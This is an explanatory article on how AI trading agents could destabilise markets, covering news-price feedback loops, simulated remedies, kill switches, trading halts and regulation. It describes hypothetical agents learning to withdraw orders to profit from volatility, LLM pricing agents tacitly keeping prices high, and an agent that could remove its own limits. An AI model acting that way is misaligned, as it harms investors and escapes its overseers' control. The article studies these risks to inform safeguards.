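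The committee was describing a risk it had not observed, but a simple example shows how such learning might work. Suppose a market-making program earns more when prices are volatile, because the gap between its buying and selling prices is wider. If it withdraws its orders when trading is unsettled, prices jump around, and it earns a large profit when it returns. A learning rule that rewards whatever came before the profit will make withdrawal more likely next time, even if nobody intends to cause a crisis.

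Crises are rare, so the program would get few chances to learn this from live trading. A firm could train it on thousands of simulated crises in a week. Whether the lesson carried over to live trading would depend on how realistically the simulator responded to the program's orders, and the models that researchers have tested don't respond realistically.

### How much of this could happen in a real market?

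AI agents may control too little money to move the whole market. If each of the 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood held $2,000, they would hold $300 million in total. Trading in US shares runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a day, so the market as a whole would hardly move even if every agent bought at once. But agents could move the price of a small company's shares. If one agent in a hundred put its whole account into the same share on the same morning, the orders would total $3 million, which is more than the daily trading in some small companies' shares.

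The simulations also include traders who can be exploited. Byrd's trader followed the feed however much it lost, and Dou's model has trend followers built in. Real investors can learn from their losses or run out of money, but some real traders do follow fixed rules. The 2010 selling program kept its sales at 9% of trading volume while prices collapsed, and stop-loss orders are designed to sell when prices fall. A planner would do best against traders like these, because they can't change their behaviour until somebody rewrites their rules.

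Competition is probably the strongest protection against these bubbles. In Dou's model, only a few speculators are large enough to matter, and each is already tempted to sell early during a bubble. In a heavily traded share, thousands of firms would be trying to sell before the price fell, and many would bet against the bubble before it grew. A new token with little liquidity and a handful of large holders is much closer to the model.

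Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do. The argument has some merit, because a university student in a laboratory is a poor substitute for a professional trader, while the same program can trade in both settings. But the programs will match only if firms use similar learning methods, and the experimental market is still a simplified one. Goldstein also notes that early theoretical work suggests humans may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

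Nobody has documented a market crisis that began because AI agents learned to manipulate prices. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because retail agents have been widely available only since 2026 and tacit coordination leaves no messages to find. For now, the most likely harm is an ordinary loss for an agent's owner, which happens when the agent trades in a thin market and mistakes its own price impact for good news.

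### Who answers for an agent's trades?

Robinhood's terms for customers who connect their own agents put the risk on the customer. The company says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". That position is reasonable for software that the customer chose and Robinhood has never seen, but it is harder to defend for the agent in Robinhood's own app, where the company selects the models and supplies the data. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares acting on that agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison leaves out that the agent can also place the order, which a friend doesn't usually do. Roberts also reports that it is unclear who would be legally liable.

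Professional firms are less able to pass on responsibility, at least in Europe. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the EU's markets supervisor stated in February 2026 that an investment firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others. American guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models, revised in April 2026, does not cover AI agents.

Manipulation is harder to deal with than losses because the usual tests depend on the trader's state of mind. An order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it. As Goldstein points out, authorities detect collusion among people by looking for explicit communication or shared intent, and the programs in these simulations have neither. An investigator therefore has to ask about the people behind the program. An owner who tells an agent to talk up a token it holds is committing a long-standing offence.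 It is much less clear how to treat an owner who asked only for profit and never checked how the agent was making it.

Some harm may involve no offence at all. Everyone who bought Halden's shares at 100.50 lost money, and nobody had tried to mislead them.

Asking the agent to explain its trades won't be enough to resolve questions about its conduct. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study in which LLMs set prices for competing sellers, and the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. Running the agent again may not reproduce its decision either, because leading models made the same decision on identical inputs only 50 to 96% of the time.

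To reconstruct one decision, a reviewer needs a record of the time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version, and any human approval or override. A survey published in November 2026 found no study that records all five.

It also found none that records coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. If the agents of five funds had each learned to hold back, each fund's log would show sensible, modest orders, and the pattern would appear only if somebody combined the five logs. Regulators can already collect orders from many firms, as they did after the 2010 crash. But those records show what each trader bought and sold, and an agent may have placed an order because of something it had read or remembered.

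## Which safeguards could interrupt the loop?

Weakening a single link can be enough to dampen the loop. The feedback strength is the product of how strongly forecasts respond to prices, orders to forecasts, and prices to orders, so halving any one of these halves it. If the feedback strength falls from 0.9 to 0.45, a lasting push to the price is amplified about 1.8 times instead of tenfold. But stopping an agent from reading stories about price rises closes only one route from prices to forecasts, because the agent still sees the price.

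### Checking where a story came from

Most source checks test whether a story is true and count how many outlets carry it. "Halden shares climb on dividend hopes" would pass, because the shares did climb. To catch the loop, a firm has to check whether the story contains any information that did not come from the price.

A filter could discard headlines that only report price moves, as Lopez-Lira and Tang's did, and trace the rest to their first publisher. A CNBC story repeated by Reuters would then count as one source. System A could also check its own order log and give less weight to stories about a share it has just bought. Strict filtering might not reduce returns much, since withholding headlines from two of Wang's trading agents hardly changed theirs. But that test replayed old prices, so it couldn't show whether filtering weakens a loop.

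Labels for machine-written text are less useful here. The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A journalist could also have written the Halden story without any AI. The loop depends on what caused the event in a story, which an authorship label doesn't show. An agent that distrusted all labelled text would also lose good information. Prices did not reverse after the favourable AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha, which suggests that those articles were informative.

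No check on text can stop a loop that runs through prices alone, such as System B's buying or a chain of stop-loss orders.

### Varying the models and the data

Using different models and data offers limited protection because different models share errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, variety may protect less as models improve.

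Kohli compared variety with other remedies in the simulated market of chatbot-managed savings, with agents managing 5% of all shares. The table shows how each remedy changed the worst-case fall that the agents caused over five days. Welfare is a client's return after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

| Remedy | Change in worst-case fall | Change in client welfare (basis points a year) |
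|---|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size | 0% (±5) | +3 (±22) |
| Views that depend more on the client | +6% (±3) | +41 (±13) |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −226 (±26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +40 (±13) |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% (±6) | −2 (±28) |
| A cap on agents' trading when it gets heavy | −35% (±4) | 0 (±21) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) | +36 (±34) |

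None of the three changes to the agents' views reduced market-wide losses. Adding noise was the worst, because agents kept trading on random changes of opinion. At the noise level in the table, they replaced their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once.

More varied views do not reduce the common selling that risk rules cause, and under the square-root rule they can do slight harm. Under that rule, each further order moves a share's price less when agents are already trading it heavily. When agents hold the same opinions about individual shares, they trade them heavily, so the common selling moves the prices of those shares somewhat less.

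Variety still limits the damage when one provider's model fails, and tailoring views to each client reduced extreme moves in individual shares relative to the market by 10 to 15%. Such moves matter more to a company like Halden than a fall in the whole market does.

### Slowing and staggering automated trades

The remedies that worked changed how and when agents traded. Spreading a sale over five days gives new buyers time to arrive. Varying the risk rules keeps clients' volatility targets and loss limits from triggering on the same day. A cap limits the agents' combined trading in the market to 10% of normal daily volume once it reaches 20%.

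Together, these three measures would reduce a worst-case fall of 1.4% to about 0.5%. They roughly halved the fall caused by a false signal that reached every provider, from 1.22% to 0.64%. In the replay of the 2020 crash, with agents managing 10% of the market, they cut the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5 (with a margin of error of 2.6 points).

Which safeguard works better depends on the agents' risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings across agents cut the worst-case fall by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. Volatility usually rises for reasons outside the agents' control, so selling slowly doesn't remove the trigger. When every agent instead halved its holdings after a 15% loss, slower trading cut the fall by 34%, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already hit the 15% limit on different days.

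The combination reduced the worst-case fall by 59 to 70% under each of 14 alternative assumptions, including price impact proportional to order size. Its effect on clients was less stable, ranging from a loss of 103 basis points a year to a gain of 273, and none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. A tighter cap used alone cut the worst-case fall by 59% but restricted trading on 54% of days, compared with 0.7% for the cap in the combination.

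These results come from agents that follow fixed rules. None of them anticipate the selling, which matters more here because a five-day sale is easier to spot than a one-day sale. A single firm may also have little reason to be the first to spread its clients' sales over five days, because its clients would get the worst prices if everyone else sold on the first day.

The cap requires a total across all platforms, but each platform sees only its own clients' trades. Kohli proposes that platforms add up their clients' trades, combine the sums under encryption and release only the total, with noise added to protect privacy. With 10 million clients, a cap based on this noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact figure. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

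Slower trading would also help with System A's original mistake. Under the square-root rule, buying a quarter of its order would have raised Halden's price by about 0.25 instead of 0.50. If the effect of each purchase had faded before the next, the news site might never have had a rise to report.

### Limits and shut-off controls

A pre-trade check is ordinary code that can block an order before it reaches the exchange, for example because the order is too large, its price is too far from the current price, or the agent has placed too many orders in a short time. A position limit restricts how much an account can hold in total. These checks don't depend on the agent's reasons for trading, so it can't bypass them with a persuasive but wrong explanation.

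A kill switch cancels an agent's waiting orders and stops new ones. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million after its system sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. This happened because staff had not updated one of its eight servers. While looking for the fault, they removed the new code from the other seven, which made the problem worse. No forecast was involved, but a limit on total orders or a quick shut-off would have contained the damage.

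The switch that stops an agent has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can change its own limits can also remove them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them.

A stopped agent still holds its shares, so someone has to decide what to do with them. Stopping agents can also hurt the market if many firms do it at once. In the 2010 flash crash, automatic pauses at individual firms were one reason buyers disappeared. An AI market maker that shuts down to protect its owner also withdraws its waiting orders.

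These controls are good at catching sudden, large errors by one firm. System A's first order would pass nearly all of them, because it was modest, close to the market price and within the agent's budget. If fifty funds placed the same order, each order would pass separately.

### Halts and price bands

Exchanges can restrict trading when prices move sharply. In the US, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares must also trade within a price band, which for large companies is typically 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

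A trading pause gives people time to check the news and place orders. It would probably have helped in the United Airlines case. Today's price bands would have stopped trading after a fall of roughly 5 or 10%, long before the fall reached 76%, and someone could have noticed the date of the story. A pause helps less when there is no fact to check, as with Citrini's scenario or a mistaken forecast that nobody has published.

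Bands don't catch slow loops, because the reference price follows the market. A share that rises steadily by 1% an hour gains more than 6% in a trading day without coming near the edge of its band. Halden's rise from 100 to 100.50 would also stay well inside the band. The market-wide halt applies only to falls, so it could not have stopped the rally on the false tariff headline in April 2025.

Halts can spread problems as well as contain them. On 24 August 2015, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 American shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because market makers couldn't price a fund while some of its holdings were not trading.

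### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Suppose the market is down 6% and a fund plans to sell over the next hour. If it expects a halt at 7%, it may sell everything now, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The finance researcher Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, showing that a halt can make prices more volatile because traders bring their orders forward.

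China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. After the first pause on 7 January, the index fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes. Regulators then suspended the system. Investors were also worried about China's currency and economy, so the rules can't explain all the selling. But with the limits only two points apart, anyone still holding shares after the first pause had a strong reason to sell before trading stopped for the day.

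American evidence is more favourable. Market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without it. The US limits are also further apart, so traders have less reason to rush after the first halt.

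AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect. The rules are public, so many agents could conclude that they should sell early, and they could act on it faster than people. The cap in Kohli's simulation might have the same problem in practice, but the simulated agents had no way to sell ahead of it.

### What does the law require of a firm with an LLM agent?

The main rules on algorithmic trading predate LLM agents but still apply to them. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as whether to place an order or its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. An LLM that chooses and places its own orders fits this definition, but one that only suggests trades to a person may not.

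An EU investment firm that trades this way must tell its regulator and test the system before using or substantially updating it. A person chosen by senior management must approve the launch. The firm needs limits on the price, size and number of orders, alerts within five seconds of a problem, and a way to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. It must also review its systems every year and test whether they can handle twice their recent peak of messages and trades.

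That last test measures whether the computers can cope, not whether the agent's beliefs make sense under stress. An LLM is also harder to test than fixed rules, because the same input can produce different decisions. If an AI company changes the model behind an agent, the trading firm may have made a substantial update without writing any code.

The EU's AI Act adds little because its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not trading. The EU's market abuse rules matter more because they let regulators treat misleading orders as manipulation based on their effect on the market, without proving that anyone intended to mislead. Traders can still defend orders placed for legitimate reasons. These rules partly close the gap left by offences such as spoofing, which require intent and are therefore hard to apply to agents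 without human-like intentions.

The UK kept largely the same trading and market abuse rules when it left the EU, but it puts more emphasis on individuals. Financial firms must assign responsibilities to named senior managers and check that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit to do so. In 2023, regulators wrote separate principles for how banks manage the risks of their models. These principles cover any technology but were written with AI in mind.

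American rules are more scattered. Under the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010, a broker that sends orders to an exchange must block those that exceed set credit limits or look like errors, and must control these checks itself. This duty covers orders from a customer's own AI agent, but the customer has no similar duty. The people chiefly responsible for designing a broker's trading algorithms must register with FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, but it is less clear who those people are when an LLM develops the strategy.

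For futures, the CFTC proposed detailed rules on automated traders in 2015, then withdrew them in 2020. It instead adopted principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing and reducing disruption from electronic trading.

All three systems focus on the individual firm or exchange, and none requires a firm to find out whether its agent shares a model, a news feed or a risk setting with its competitors' agents.

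### Breeden's question about a market-wide stop

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed such collective risks at a central bankers' conference in June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research, not a proposal. She also noted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

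A stop aimed only at AI agents would require a way to identify them. Firms in the EU already name the algorithm behind an investment decision in their transaction reports, but each firm chooses its own names, so regulators can't tell from the names whether two algorithms run on the same LLM. A stop on all trading avoids this problem but also shuts out the people who might buy.

The Bank of England is using Project Logos, a set of simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, to study which features of an AI agent's design lead to herding. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the agents act as portfolio managers in the simulated markets. The researchers could also test whether giving agents public goals alongside profit would help, for example by penalising sales into a falling market. Breeden's speech gave no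 results.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) suggests why the work is worth doing. It placed leading LLMs in three simplified financial settings and found substantial fragility, although nobody had told the agents to cause instability.

### Did the Bank of England change its mind?

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, seems to have changed his view of AI in financial markets within about a year. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from it at the time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). In November 2026 he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The Bank's *Speeches* page lists a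 talk he gave the day before that report, "Principals and Agents", at a workshop on quantitative finance.

But Hall had expressed similar worries much earlier. His *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discussed two ways firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (Milliken, 2024) quotes him as saying that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock". Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* also reports his warning that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In 2025 he also named herding as a potential risk. His statements are consistent if the danger was still in the future but has been getting closer.

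In November 2026, the committee as a whole still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, and it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of firms answering the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover every kind of financial work, so they don't show how many agents trade.

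International bodies have mostly focused on individual institutions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, consulted in June on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter reports that the consultation sets out 12 practices, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling.

Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* highlights cyberattacks and a fall in overconcentrated AI investments from his warning, but not trading loops.

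In October 2024, an International Monetary Fund report suggested that regulators and exchanges consider new ways to respond to volatility, or changes to existing ones, as AI speeds up trading.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

The Bank's main defence of its present approach came in April 2026, after Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of waiting to see what happened. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) argued that outcome-based rules stay useful as technology changes, and that the industry had welcomed this flexibility. Many respondents to a 2022 consultation had seen no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. Breeden also cited evidence that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk.

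The industry's approval is weak evidence that the rules would stop fifty firms from making the same mistake, because a firm that approves may be saying, accurately, only that the rules don't stop it from using AI. The evidence on adoption is more persuasive, but it could soon be out of date, and even according to the letter, the risks may increase rapidly.

The parliamentary committee wanted stress tests for market shocks caused by AI, and the Bank replied that it was building AI scenarios into its wider testing. The committee also wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would give regulators oversight of the services they provide to finance. The government had designated none by December 2025. Such oversight could reduce the risk of an outage or a faulty update at a company that many funds rely on, but a model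 that works as intended can still misread a headline for all of them.

By June, Breeden was more openly doubtful about the existing framework. She said its designers did not have autonomous agents in mind, and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic.

There is a good case for technology-neutral rules to deal with mistakes by a single firm. A limit on order size works whether an LLM, a simple program or a tired trader made the mistake, and Knight's failure had nothing to do with AI. The gap is in how firms' systems behave together, and closing it doesn't require a special law for AI. The agents in Kohli's simulation were not LLMs, and the remedies that worked there would apply equally to older automated advisers. A rule that made firms vary their volatility targets could be as technology-neutral as a limit on order size.
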